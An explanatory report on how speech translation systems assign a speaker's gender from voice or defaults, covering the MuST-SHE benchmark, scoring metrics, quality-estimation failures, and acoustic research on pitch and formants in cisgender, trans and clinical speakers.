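# Gender bias in speech translation: how systems infer a speaker's gender from the voice, and whom this harms

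## Why a translation system must choose a gender for the speaker

Speech translation is the automatic translation of spoken language into text or speech in another language. Some sentences don't indicate the speaker's gender in the original language, but a system has to choose one to translate them. For example, a woman would say "I was born and brought up in Mumbai" in Italian as "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai", and a man would say "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". The Italian participles must end in -a or -o, while the English words are the same for any speaker. *Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) includes this sentence, which a woman spoke in a TED talk, among the examples in its test of translation systems.

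A translation system must choose a gender for the speaker only when a word about the speaker has no gender in the source language but needs one in the target language. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) calls such words speaker-referring. In the French sentence "Je suis née et j'ai grandi à Mumbai" ("I was born and grew up in Mumbai"), only "née" shows the speaker's gender, and only in writing, since "née" and the masculine "né" sound alike. Spanish can express the same thing without showing gender, as "Nací y crecí en Mumbai". But if the speaker then says "I was tired", the Spanish for "tired" is "cansada" for a woman and "cansado" for a man.

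### Notional and grammatical gender

Languages differ in how much they require speakers to express gender. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi et al., 2021) sorts them into three groups. Genderless languages, such as Turkish and Finnish, express a person's gender only in a few basic words like "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages, such as English and Danish, also have gendered pronouns and a few gendered nouns like "actress". In grammatical gender languages, such as Italian, French, Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a gender class, and articles, adjectives and many verb forms must agree with it. The Turkish sentence "O iyi bir arkadaş" can mean either "he is a good friend" or "she is a good friend". In Spanish, the friend must be either "un buen amigo" or "una buena amiga", with gender marked on all three words.

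Many linguists say "natural gender", but Savoldi and colleagues say "notional" because the older term suggests that the categories come from biology.

English marks gender mostly with "he" and "she", but people call themselves "I" and "me", which don't show gender. A person talking about themselves in English therefore gives a translator fewer clues to gender than a person talking about someone else. According to *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025), this is probably why so much of the work on gender in text translation, including the earliest, dealt with transcribed speech.

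Sometimes the words of a sentence reveal a person's gender. In "Two of her dearest friends, these older women", "friends" must be "amiche" in Italian because "women" gives their gender, and in "as a mother, I was worried", "mother" gives the speaker's. Bentivogli and colleagues therefore separated such sentences in their test from those where the correct translation depends only on the speaker's gender and the words do not reveal it.

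Human translators face the same problem. Daphne du Maurier never states the gender of the cook in her novel *Rebecca*, so translators into five grammatical gender languages chose whether to make the character a man or a woman. An interpreter at a meeting can ask, but translation software usually produces a translation without asking.

### Where the voice gets lost

The system's output depends partly on what information reaches the step that picks the words. The two main designs begin with the same recording. Software cuts the audio into short frames and measures the energy at each frequency in each frame. Together, the frames form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Some systems use a more compact description instead. The direct system that Bentivogli and colleagues built received 40 numbers for each frame.

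A direct system goes from this input to translated text without writing out the English first. Its encoder, the first half of the network, turns the frames into a sequence of vectors, each of which also reflects the surrounding sound. Its decoder, the second half, produces the translation one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At every step the decoder assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary:

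*p*(next token | tokens so far, audio)

After "Sono", the system chooses between "nata" and "nato". It adds the chosen word to the tokens so far, which makes the matching form, "cresciuta" or "cresciuto", more likely two words later.

A cascade splits the job. A speech recogniser converts the audio into an English transcript, and a separate translation model, with an encoder and decoder of its own, works from that transcript alone:

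*p*(next token | tokens so far, transcript)

If a man and a woman both say the Mumbai sentence and the recogniser gets every word right, the two transcripts are identical. The translation model then computes identical probabilities and, unless it picks words partly at random, outputs the same Italian for both speakers, so one of them gets the wrong form. Better speech recognition cannot fix this, because the transcripts were already perfect. Bentivogli and colleagues point out that a cascade can recover the speaker's gender only if somebody supplies it from outside, for instance as a label attached to the transcript.

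In the direct system, the two recordings differ, and the difference can reach the decoder. The relevant differences are mostly in pitch and formants. Pitch, the perceived height of a voice, follows the fundamental frequency (F0), the rate at which the vocal folds vibrate. Conti and colleagues look for F0 between 80 and 350 hertz. Formants are the resonances of the vocal tract. The lowest two (F1 and F2) fall roughly between 350 and 2,500 hertz and distinguish vowels, but like pitch, they also differ on average between men and women.

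A model may not use the speaker's voice even when it is available. Its encoder can discard information that did not help during training, and direct systems vary a good deal in what they keep.

Cascades are also still in use. They have long had more training data than direct systems, because translated text is much more plentiful than translated speech. In the 2020 experiment, the cascade's text translator trained on 70 million English–Italian sentence pairs, while the direct system had about 250,000 pairs from talks and a second corpus of read speech. Newer direct systems include speech LLMs, which are large language models that accept audio as input. *Hearing to Translate* (2025) compared six speech LLMs with four conventional direct systems and twelve cascades, and the cascades still beat most of the speech LLMs on translation quality. Anyone choosing a system on overall quality alone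 could well end up with a cascade, which translates without access to the speaker's voice.

### Five things that go by the name of gender

"The speaker's gender" can mean at least five different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from treating them as the same.

Sex characteristics are features of the body, such as chromosomes, reproductive organs and, more relevant to the voice, the size of the vocal folds and the length of the vocal tract. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither. The perceived gender of a voice is a listener's judgment that a recording sounds like a man or a woman, and listeners may disagree. The pronouns a person uses are a social convention between that person and the people around them. Grammatical gender is a property of words and usually has nothing to do with people. The word for "moon", for example, is masculine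 in German and feminine in French.

For many speakers the first four agree and the fifth follows without thought, but for others the first four conflict. A woman whom strangers on the telephone take for a man may be transgender, with a voice that deepened at puberty, or may simply have a low voice. Either way she says "sono nata" in Italian, but a system that went by her voice would have her say "sono nato". *Gender bias and human language technology* (2021), from FBK, the Italian research institute behind several of these studies, gives the example of boys whose voices are still high. Pronouns do not always determine the Italian form either. English "they" has no established equivalent in Italian, where the new ending -ə is one of several proposals.

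A translation system has to output grammatical gender, but audio gives it, at best, an estimate of how listeners would perceive the voice. The correct output depends on the speaker's identity and the forms the speaker accepts, and the audio contains neither. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues define misgendering as the use of gendered language that does not reflect a person's identity, so a translation can match the voice and still misgender the speaker.

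Some researchers also treat a speaker's voice as evidence of gender. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses a language model to score translations, and its prompt for gender accuracy includes the instruction "Listen carefully to the speaker's voice in the audio to determine their gender". Under the same prompt, a translation should score low if its gender is wrong "or ambiguous", so one that avoided specifying gender would lose marks. Conti and colleagues study how models use the voice but explicitly decline to recommend the practice, warning that inferring gender from vocal characteristics risks equating gender with sex.

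### What decides the form when the words do not

When the content of a sentence doesn't indicate the speaker's gender, a system can choose a gendered form in three ways. It can use the speaker's voice, if it has access to it. It can follow stereotypes associated with the content. Or it can use the masculine form regardless, which is called the masculine default.

Stereotypes are easiest to see in text translation, where no voice can influence the result. The Finnish pronoun "hän" means both "he" and "she". In February 2025 Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues gave DeepL and Google Translate two Finnish sentences with "hän" as the subject, one about a doctor and one about a nurse. Both services returned "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

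Translation systems can default to the masculine even when nothing in the content suggests a man. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger drew attention to this in 2014, after running an interview she had given through a commercial translation system. The system repeatedly called her "he", even though the text contained several feminine references to her. She attributed this to the greater frequency of "he" on the web.

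A decade later, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues report a consensus among researchers that large language models, both proprietary and open, still reinforce stereotypes and default to masculine forms when they translate. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) notes that the usual tests for text translation mostly check whether the gender in the output matches the source. Such tests do not show whether a model relied on the context or on a stereotype, or which gender it assumed beforehand.

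Bentivogli and colleagues found that their direct system gave women feminine forms more often than their cascade did, in both Italian and French, but it still clearly favoured the masculine. Voice, stereotype and the masculine default can therefore all influence the same model, and a single translation rarely shows which one determined the gender. If a man says "I am an engineer" and the Italian comes out masculine, any of the three could be the reason. If a woman says "I am a nurse" and gets a feminine noun, the reason may be her voice or the word "nurse". The Mumbai sentence is more useful because being born somewhere is not stereotypically male or female. If a system translates it with "nata" for women and "nato" for men, the voice is the most likely explanation.

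Most of what is known about stereotypes and defaults comes from research on text translation. Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues reviewed 133 papers on gender in automatic translation, covering work up to 2024, and seven of them dealt with speech translation.

### Live speech translation in late 2026

There is little research on this technology, considering how many people now carry it. Google Translate offers live audio translation in more than 70 languages, and more than a third of the sessions last longer than five minutes, according to Kapur's *Google Translate rolls out new upgrades for iOS and Android* (2026). Apple's *Translate in-person conversations with AirPods* explains how to hear a conversation partner in one's own language through earphones, with the processing done on the phone. In April 2026, Microsoft added a mode for two-language conversations to the speech-to-speech interpreter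 in Teams meetings (Lee, 2026, *Keep two-language meetings flowing with consecutive interpretation in Teams*). Other companies can buy the technology for their own products. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced a model that translates from more than 70 languages into 13, and Deutsche Telekom is testing it for customer support.

Google has published the most detail about how its system works. *Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes a direct model that turns audio into audio. Google uses it in Meet video calls and on Pixel 10 phones, which also use a cascade to cover more languages. Google built the direct model to reduce delay and imitate the speaker's voice, not for any reason related to gender. The model lags about two seconds behind the speaker, whereas the cascade lagged four to five seconds and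 spoke in a generic voice.

Google's engineers made the training data by transcribing recordings, machine-translating the clips into the target language, and synthesising the translations in the original speaker's voice. If the translation step worked from the transcripts alone, as in an ordinary cascade, it had no access to the voice when it chose between "nata" and "nato". A direct model trained on such examples would then learn the masculine default, even though it receives the audio. This is an inference from the published description. The engineers mention automated filters for accuracy, but they don't mention how the speaker's gender is translated, and neither does OpenAI in its announcement.

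Imitating the speaker's voice adds another complication. In *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, from June 2026, Google promises translated speech that keeps the speaker's intonation, pacing and pitch. If the wording defaults to the masculine, the other people on an Italian call will hear "sono nato", the masculine form of "I was born", in something close to a woman's own voice.

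## What counts as the correct gender, and how it is measured

To measure how often a system gives speakers the wrong gendered form, researchers need recordings of people talking about themselves and a record of which forms are right for each speaker. Much of the evidence on speech translation comes from one such dataset, MuST-SHE, which Bentivogli and colleagues built for their 2020 experiment. In 2025 Conti and colleagues reported that no other speech translation dataset had the annotations they needed to study words that refer to the speaker.

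### How MuST-SHE works

MuST-SHE is a benchmark of short segments from English TED talks, each with audio, a transcript and a human translation. The first version covered Italian and French and had 2,136 segments from 273 speakers. The current version also covers Spanish and has 3,367 segments from 295 speakers, according to FBK's web page, *MuST-SHE*.

Many sentences in a talk can be translated without choosing a gender, so Bentivogli and colleagues searched MuST-C, a larger corpus of translated TED talks, for sentences that do require a choice. They used patterns that matched gender agreement in Italian and French. They also used word lists, one of which held more than 1,000 English job titles. They then checked the results by hand and picked a set with about as many feminine forms as masculine ones.

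Every segment contains at least one English word about a person that needs a gender in translation. Category 1 contains sentences like the Mumbai one, whose words don't reveal the speaker's gender, and Category 2 contains sentences whose words reveal the person's gender. Scoring the categories separately helps because a system can handle one well and the other badly. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues found in *FBK@IWSLT Test Suites Task* (2024) that English–German systems translated both genders about equally well when the context gave the gender, but tended to use masculine forms for ambiguous words about the speaker.

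For each human translation, Bentivogli and colleagues wrote a second, wrong version in which every gender-marked word has the opposite gender and nothing else changes. In the Mumbai sentence, "nata" and "cresciuta" become "nato" and "cresciuto". A program can then search a system's output for "nata" and "nato" and record which one it finds. A second linguist repeated the work independently and disagreed with the first on about 11% of the wrong versions. All the disagreements were oversights, which they corrected.

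### Scoring a translation by hand

The two measures now in use come from *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020). Suppose a test set has *N* annotated gender-marked words. The system produces *C* of them in the correct gender and *W* of them in the opposite gender. Then:

term coverage = (*C* + *W*) / *N*

gender accuracy = *C* / (*C* + *W*)

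Term coverage is the share of annotated words that the system produced in either gender. Gender accuracy is the share of covered words that have the correct gender.

For example, four women might each say the Mumbai sentence and get a different translation from the same system. The reference translation has two annotated words, "nata" and "cresciuta".

| Invented translation | *C* | *W* | Term coverage | Gender accuracy |
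|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai | 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai | 0 | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Sono nata a Mumbai e ci ho passato l'infanzia ("I was born in Mumbai and spent my childhood there") | 1 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Vengo da Mumbai e ho passato lì l'infanzia ("I come from Mumbai and spent my childhood there") | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

Across all four translations, the system got three of the eight annotated words right and two wrong. Its term coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%, and its gender accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. "Passato" doesn't count, because after "ho" it has the same form for any speaker. The last translation is good Italian and suits a speaker of any gender, but it lowers the system's coverage and doesn't change its accuracy.

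The direct systems that Gaido and colleagues tested covered between 50% and 62% of the annotated words. In a sample of translations the researchers read, about a third of the uncovered cases were mistakes. For example, all three systems they examined turned a woman's "When I was a kid" into the French for "when I was killed". The other two thirds gave the right meaning in different words from the reference. Two of the systems, for instance, translated a woman's "I was elected" as "Fui selezionata" ("I was selected"). This is correctly feminine, but the scoring program ignores it because the reference has "eletta".

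Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022), in *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens*, had linguists check every uncovered word in the output of three kinds of direct system. The systems had often reworded the sentence so that it needed no gendered form, which a benchmark with only masculine and feminine answers can't score. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, also checked uncovered words by hand. They found that the gender of synonyms was right or wrong in much the same pattern as the gender of covered words. Gender accuracy is therefore a fair guide to how a system behaves when it uses a gendered word, but it doesn't show how often the system avoids one.

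The scoring program only matches strings of letters, so it can count the wrong article. In an Italian translation, for example, it can mistake the "la" of an unrelated feminine noun for the article that refers to the speaker. Articles make up about a fifth of the annotated words in the version that Savoldi and colleagues used. Conti and colleagues leave articles out, as does *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which introduced the method they use to trace a gendered word back to parts of the audio.

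The program also scores each word separately, although the gender of some words depends on that of others. One woman in the benchmark says "I was the classic Asian student", and the reference has "la classica studentessa asiatica", with four feminine words. A system that chooses the masculine "studente" will make the other three masculine to match, so one wrong choice counts as four errors. In the sample that Gaido and colleagues read, nouns always agreed with their articles and adjectives, but words without such a link could differ in gender. For a woman who introduced herself with "As a researcher, a professor", two systems wrote the feminine "chercheuse" followed by the masculine "professeur".

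The word counts are also small. After excluding articles and uncovered words, Conti and colleagues were left with 309 to 453 words per language and model type. If about 180 of these are feminine and a system gets 80% of them right, the usual margin of error is about six percentage points either way. The true uncertainty is larger because many words come from the same speaker or the same phrase, so a gap of two or three points between systems is weak evidence of a real difference.

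An overall accuracy of 50% can also be misleading. On a balanced test, a system that always chose the masculine would score about 50%, getting every man right and every woman wrong, and so would a system that chose at random. Researchers therefore report accuracy separately for feminine and masculine words.

### The 2020 comparison of direct systems and cascades

Bentivogli and colleagues compared a direct system with two cascades. One was an ordinary cascade. In the other, the researchers attached a label with the speaker's gender to each transcript. They hadn't yet separated coverage from accuracy, so their figures are percentages of all annotated words, including those the system never produced. The results for Category 1 in Italian were:

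| System | Feminine words, correct | Feminine words, wrong | Masculine words, correct | Masculine words, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 15.9 | 34.5 | 40.0 | 12.0 |
| Direct system | 26.7 | 27.2 | 46.3 | 6.8 |
| Cascade with gender label | 43.0 | 10.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 |

When a woman was speaking, the ordinary cascade had a rough gender accuracy of 32%, the direct system 50%, and the cascade with the label 81%. Accuracy here is the share of correct (feminine) forms divided by the sum of the correct and wrong (masculine) shares. The systems ranked in the same order in French.

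The direct system was better than the cascade at telling men and women apart, and in sentences whose words don't reveal the speaker's gender, the likely reason is its access to the voice. The systems also differed in other ways, including their training data, which could have given the direct system a weaker masculine default. But a weaker default alone would have produced more feminine forms for men, and the direct system produced fewer. Its rough accuracy for men was 87%, against 77% for the cascade.

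These were research systems from 2020, and newer models vary widely in how much they use the voice. The experiment is still a useful warning about BLEU, the standard measure of translation quality at the time, which counts the words and short word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference. On the full Italian benchmark, the ordinary cascade scored 24.1, the cascade with the label 23.8 and the direct system 21.5. The ordinary cascade, which got women's gender wrong most of the time, scored slightly higher than the cascade with the label, which mostly got it right, although the difference was not statistically significant.

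BLEU did not reflect the improvement because it gives gendered words no special weight. Only about 2,000 of the benchmark's roughly 30,000 words are gender-marked. A system can get many of these wrong and lose very little, and slightly better word choices elsewhere will make up for it. Gaido and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale. When they gave an Italian system the speaker's gender, its gender accuracy rose from 56% to 87%, but its BLEU score rose only from 27.5 to 27.8.

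Bentivogli and colleagues tried to make BLEU measure gender by computing it twice, once against the correct references and once against the wrong ones. A system that handles gender well should score much lower against the wrong references. For Italian, the score dropped 1.8 points for both the direct system and the ordinary cascade, so the two looked equally good. This was partly because the comparison mixed the two categories, and the cascade did better with women in Category 2. The difference appeared only in counts of the gendered words themselves, made separately for each category.

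### Where the labels come from

All of these scores depend on which form is labelled correct for each speaker. According to *The Unheard Alternative*, MuST-SHE's labels follow how speakers identified themselves in their public profiles when the researchers made the dataset. For MuST-C, the larger corpus, Gaido and colleagues found each speaker's page on the TED website and noted by hand whether the description used "he" or "she". FBK's *Annotation of MuST-C talks with speakers' gender information* puts the total at 2,545 talks. In the part of the data that Gaido and colleagues describe, men gave 1,569 talks and women gave 725.

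They decided against letting software guess each speaker's gender from the recording, although it would have been much quicker, because software that relies on pitch often confuses women with children. They also objected to sorting people by the sound of their voices, which is especially likely to misclassify transgender speakers.

A label of "she" records that a person accepts "she" in English. Gaido and colleagues say that this is not the same as the person's gender identity, and FBK adds only that speakers "most likely" want the translation to match. Later work can be less careful, as when Conti and colleagues say that the labels reflect "speakers' self-identified gender". The distinction doesn't matter for most speakers, but a non-binary person might accept "she" in English and still not want to be called "nata" in Italian, which the label would mark as correct. Profiles can also be newer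 than the talks. If a speaker's pronouns and voice both changed in between, the label reflects the new pronouns but the recording has the earlier voice.

Some speakers' profiles used "they". Gaido and colleagues left these speakers out of their training data because there were very few of them and because the human translations of their talks didn't use gender-neutral language, so a system could not have learned it from those translations. Conti and colleagues note that no speech dataset has comparable annotations for non-binary forms. MuST-SHE therefore can't measure how well a system translates speakers who use "they".

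Nearly all the voices in these recordings also sound the way listeners would expect from the labels. Gaido and colleagues write that people whose voices don't match expectations, such as some transgender speakers, children and people with voice disorders, are "almost absent" from MuST-C. Experiments by Fucci and colleagues also suggest that the voices match the labels. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict "he" or "she" from a direct model's internal representation of the audio. On the Category 1 recordings, it identified about 99% of the women and between 87% and 94% of the men, depending on the target language.

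A system that followed the voice perfectly would therefore score almost perfectly on Category 1, and so would a system that knew which forms each speaker wanted, so the score cannot be used to distinguish them. Suppose that 3 of 300 speakers had voices that listeners would misjudge, and that everyone in the test said about the same number of gendered words. The system that followed the voice would misgender all three but lose only one percentage point. High gender accuracy is good evidence that a system works for women and men with typical voices, but very weak evidence that it works for anyone else. Gaido and colleagues had so few recordings of such speakers that they had to simulate them by attaching the opposite gender label to ordinary recordings.

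Bentivogli and colleagues describe Category 1 as "Gender info in audio", which implies that the voice is enough to determine the speaker's gender. But the audio contains only the voice, and the gender label came from another source. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that using the voice could raise a system's accuracy on benchmarks like MuST-SHE, though they don't recommend it.

### Can automatic metrics detect the wrong gender?

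MuST-SHE only works for sentences that linguists have already annotated. To check a system on other recordings, developers often use quality estimation, in which a trained model scores a translation without a human reference. Most of these models take a transcript of the source as input, but some take the audio, so they could in principle detect when a translation uses masculine forms for a female speaker. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, which Züfle, Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, tests whether they detect these errors.

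The researchers took 1,612 pairs of translations from MuST-SHE. Each pair has one translation with the correct gender and one with the wrong gender, and a good metric should score the correct one higher. If *N* is the number of pairs, then:

pairwise accuracy = (pairs in which the correct translation gets the higher score) / *N*

A metric that chose at random and never gave equal scores would be right 50% of the time. COMETKiwi, a widely used metric, was right 55% to 62% of the time, depending on the language. It takes only text as input, so this small advantage must come from clues in the text. BLASER and SpeechQE both take the audio as input, but BLASER was right about 52% of the time and SpeechQE only 31% to 37%. The researchers then used a speech LLM, Qwen2.5-Omni, as the judge. Even when the prompt included an instruction to listen for the speaker's gender, the model was right in only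 32% to 38% of the pairs when it had the audio alone.

Results below 50% come mostly from ties, rather than from these metrics favoring the wrong gender. The formula counts a pair as correct only if the correct translation scores strictly higher, so a tie counts as a failure. If a metric gives equal scores in 30 pairs out of 100, scores the correct translation higher in 35 and scores the wrong one higher in 35, its pairwise accuracy is 35%, even though it is right in half of the pairs that aren't ties. When Qwen2.5-Omni received only the text, it gave equal scores to most pairs, and its accuracy on the rest was exactly 50%.

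A metric without access to the audio should score the two translations equally, since both fit the transcript equally well. The formula penalises such ties anyway, so a low score could mean either that the metric rates the translations equally or that it prefers the wrong one. For metrics that do receive the audio, a tie means that they failed to use it.

One reason for the failure is that some metrics score a translation largely without comparing it with what the speaker said. The researchers trained two metrics that took speech in place of a transcript, and these did little better than chance on gender. When the researchers replaced every recording with a random one, the metrics' agreement with human rankings of translations hardly fell. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, one went from 20.1 to 17.0 and the other from 17.8 to 15.4.

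Qwen2.5-Omni did use the audio, since its agreement with the human rankings collapsed when it got the wrong recordings. A probe could also recover the speaker's gender from its internal states with high accuracy, but this information had no reliable effect on the scores. Further training on human quality ratings didn't help, and the researchers suspect that such ratings contain too few cases in which the speaker's gender decides whether a translation is good.

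A company that compares two systems with these metrics could replace one that gets women's forms right with one that doesn't, and see no drop in the score. The researchers call for training data that directly addresses gender and other information in the voice. If that data has the same kind of labels and voices as MuST-SHE, a metric trained on it could favor any translation that matches the sound of the voice, even one that misgenders the speaker.

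## How well a voice indicates a person's gender

Benchmarks like MuST-SHE contain very few speakers whose voices would lead a listener to mistake their gender. Phoneticians and voice clinicians have recorded many more such speakers, and their measurements better show when a voice is a poor indicator of a person's gender.

### Pitch and formants in adults

Most of the difference between men's and women's voices appears at puberty. As Cartei, Cowles and Reby explain in *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* (2012), testosterone enlarges the larynx, and men's vocal folds are about 60% longer than women's (16 millimetres against 10). Longer folds vibrate more slowly, which lowers the pitch. The male larynx also moves down the throat, and men are taller on average, so the vocal tract (the tube from the vocal folds to the lips) is about 18 centimetres long in men and 15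 in women.

A longer tube has lower resonances. If the vocal tract had the same width all the way along, its formants would be:

*F*ᵢ = (2*i* − 1) × *c* / 4*L*

Here *i* is the number of the formant, *c* is the speed of sound (about 35,000 centimetres per second) and *L* is the length of the tube. An 18-centimetre tube has its first two formants at 486 and 1,458 hertz, and a 15-centimetre tube has them at 583 and 1,750. Neighbouring formants are *c*/2*L* apart, which is 972 hertz in the longer tube and 1,167 in the shorter. The tongue and lips make different vowels by moving individual formants far from these values, but the average spacing still reflects the length of the tube.

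Cartei and colleagues measured the vowels of 14 women and 17 men, all British students reading single words. The averages, in hertz, were:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch (F0) | 202 | 108 |
| F1 | 648 | 473 |
| F2 | 1,925 | 1,620 |
| F3 | 2,917 | 2,609 |
| F4 | 4,090 | 3,509 |
| Formant spacing | 1,182 | 1,022 |

The men's pitch was little more than half the women's, while their formants were only about 14% closer together.

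Individuals vary a good deal around such averages. Hodges-Simeon, Grail and colleagues (2021), in *Testosterone therapy masculinizes speech and gender presentation in transgender men*, recorded 34 cisgender (not transgender) men and 32 cisgender women reading the same passage. The men's pitch ranged from 90 to 152 hertz and the women's from 133 to 239, so a speaker between 133 and 152 could belong to either group. Vocal tract length, which the researchers estimated from the formants, overlapped more, ranging from 15.3 to 19.0 centimetres in the men and from 13.7 to 16.6 in the women.

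Judging from the averages and spreads in that study, a pitch cut-off at about 143 hertz would misclassify roughly 3% of the men and 3% of the women, if pitch follows a bell curve in each group. The best cut-off for vocal tract length would misclassify about 12%. Pitch alone is therefore a very good guide to gender for cisgender adults.

How well pitch indicates gender also depends on the language. *Can acoustic measurements predict gender perception in the voice?* (Martinho, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which men and women differ relatively little in pitch in Danish and more in Russian. In Wu Chinese, their average pitch is nearly the same. Anatomy is unlikely to vary that much between countries, so part of the difference must come from habit.

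### What speakers learn

Adults can deliberately change both their pitch and their formants. Cartei and colleagues asked their students to read the words again, sounding as feminine as possible and then as masculine as possible. Without coaching, the men raised their average pitch from 108 to 152 hertz to sound feminine, almost half the distance to the women's normal average. The women lowered their pitch only from 202 to 186 hertz to sound masculine. Both groups closed about a third of the gap in formant spacing.

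Children seem to learn some gendered speech habits early. Before puberty, boys and girls don't differ reliably in vocal anatomy, and Cartei and Reby (2013) note in *Effect of Formant Frequency Spacing on Perceived Gender in Pre-Pubertal Children's Voices* that they don't differ in pitch either. Yet boys speak with lower formants than girls. They may lower their formants by rounding their lips or lowering the larynx, both of which lengthen the vocal tract.

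Adult listeners can identify a child's gender from the voice, though not very reliably. Barreda and Assmann (2021) cite an experiment in which listeners correctly identified the gender of five- and six-year-olds about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another experiment the figure was about 82%, but those speakers were between 8 and 18, so many of the boys' voices had probably broken. When Cartei and Reby altered the formant spacing in recordings of four eight-year-olds, adults' answers shifted gradually from "male" to "female".

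A translation system trained on adult speakers may do worse than these listeners, because a young boy's pitch is closer to a woman's than to a man's.

Pronunciation habits also differ between communities. *Interrogating the cisgender listening subject in the study of trans voices* (2024) examined how non-binary speakers in San Francisco and in Columbus, Ohio, pronounce the sound /s/, which cisgender men and women tend to pronounce differently. Both communities had patterns opposite to the cisgender ones, and their members accepted these as normal. A listener familiar only with cisgender speech, or a system trained only on it, could easily misjudge these speakers' gender.

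### Separating pitch from formants

In natural speech, a low pitch usually comes with low formants, so recordings alone don't show which one listeners rely on. For *The role of f0 and formant frequencies*, Hillenbrand and Clark (2009) took 25 sentences spoken by men and 25 spoken by women, and used a speech synthesiser to shift the pitch, the formants or both towards values typical of the other sex. Listeners then judged whether a man or a woman was speaking.

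Shifting both pitch and formants changed the perceived sex about 82% of the time. In the remaining cases, listeners still heard the original sex, so the voices must have contained other clues. Shifting only one usually did not change the perceived sex, although pitch had somewhat more influence than formants.

In other experiments, formants played a larger role. Hodges-Simeon and colleagues cite one in which listeners still recognised women's voices as female after researchers had lowered the pitch into the male range. In others, researchers changed pitch and formants by equally noticeable amounts, and formants had the larger effect on how masculine a voice seemed. Pitch may seem more important in ordinary speech partly because men and women differ much more in pitch than in formants.

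*Voice gender diversity* (Rosi and McGettigan, 2025) reviewed 45 studies that included transgender, non-binary or synthetic voices. Pitch was the strongest predictor of how listeners perceived a speaker's gender, and formants also mattered. In whispered speech, which has no pitch because the vocal folds don't vibrate, the second formant became an important cue. Most of the studies (30) included trans women, but only nine included trans men.

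### Cisgender people with unusually low or high voices

Reinke's oedema is a swelling of the vocal folds, caused mainly by smoking, that lowers the voice. Cardoso López, Tenesaca Pintado and Rodríguez Paramás (2026), in *Identification of Patients with Reinke's Edema Through Biomechanical Voice Analysis*, compared 26 women who had the condition with 52 who had healthy voices. Each woman held an "ah" at her natural pitch. The pitch was below 160 hertz for about 72% of the patients, compared with 4% of the healthy women. For one patient with a severe case, it was 128 hertz, well within the male range.

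Surgeons can remove the excess tissue of Reinke's edema, which raises the pitch of the voice. *Comparison of acoustic measures before and after phonomicrosurgery of women with Reinke's edema* reports that the average pitch of six women rose from 132 to 174 hertz. A translation system that went by pitch could give such a woman the masculine "sono nato" before the operation and the feminine "sono nata" after it. Many cases are milder, however. The women in *Phonosurgery of Reinke's edema with microdebrider* averaged 182 hertz before surgery, which is low for a woman but well above most men's pitch.

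Men with puberphonia have the opposite problem, keeping a high, boyish pitch after puberty. The patients in *The Effect of Phoniatric and Logopedic Rehabilitation on the Voice* (2025) had an average pitch of 200 hertz before voice therapy, almost exactly the women's average in the British study, and 111 hertz after it. Their formants hardly changed. The second formant was 1,651 hertz before therapy and 1,618 after, both close to the British men's average. Before therapy, these men had a typical woman's pitch but roughly a typical man's formants, so the gender a system inferred would depend on which feature it weighted more.

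Other men have persistently high voices and choose surgery to lower them. Alkan, Yeşilli Puzella and Yelken (2026) write in *Fundamental frequency outcomes after type III thyroplasty in cisgender men* that such a voice can be a practical, psychological and social burden.

### Trans men and trans women

Testosterone thickens the vocal folds of adults too, and many trans men take it partly for that reason. Hodges-Simeon and colleagues recorded 26 men and four non-binary people who were taking it. Their average pitch was 117 hertz, against 111 for the cisgender men, and all 30 fell within the cisgender men's range. But their estimated vocal tract length averaged 15.7 centimetres, between the cisgender women's 15.0 and the cisgender men's 16.9. Seven of them had a shorter estimated length than any of the cisgender men.

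Results are often less complete than in this group. *Application of the transgender male voice questionnaire in a Brazilian population sample* cites a meta-analysis of 19 studies by Ziegler and colleagues, in which 21% of people had not reached the usual pitch range of cisgender men after at least a year on testosterone. According to *Toward a Protocol for Transmasculine Voice*, trans men who have started testosterone often report that people misgender them because of their voices. Hodges-Simeon and colleagues cite a figure of 25% for those who were still sometimes taken for women on the telephone. A telephone listener is a fair comparison for a translation system, since both receive only the voice.

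Oestrogen doesn't raise a voice that testosterone deepened at puberty, so a trans woman who wants a higher voice needs training or surgery. Martinho, Dias and Constantini (2025), in *Different measures of fundamental frequency and vocal satisfaction*, measured 11 trans women and seven trans men in Brazil. None had had voice training for their transition, and most had taken hormones. When the participants counted from one to ten, the women's pitch averaged 145 hertz and the men's 139. The difference was not statistically significant, and pitch would have been almost useless for telling these women and men apart.

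Martinho, Lopes and colleagues played 236 listeners recordings of what appear to be the same speakers, along with cisgender and non-binary speakers. The listeners rated each voice from −50 (very masculine) to 50 (very feminine). The table gives each group's median pitch while counting, and the average rating that cisgender listeners with no professional training in voice gave its speech.

| Speakers | Median pitch (Hz) | Average rating |
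|---|---|---|
| 11 cisgender women | 209 | 42 |
| 7 trans men | 135 | 4 |
| 11 trans women | 136 | −11 |
| 7 non-binary people | 120 | −17 |
| 11 cisgender men | 120 | −38 |

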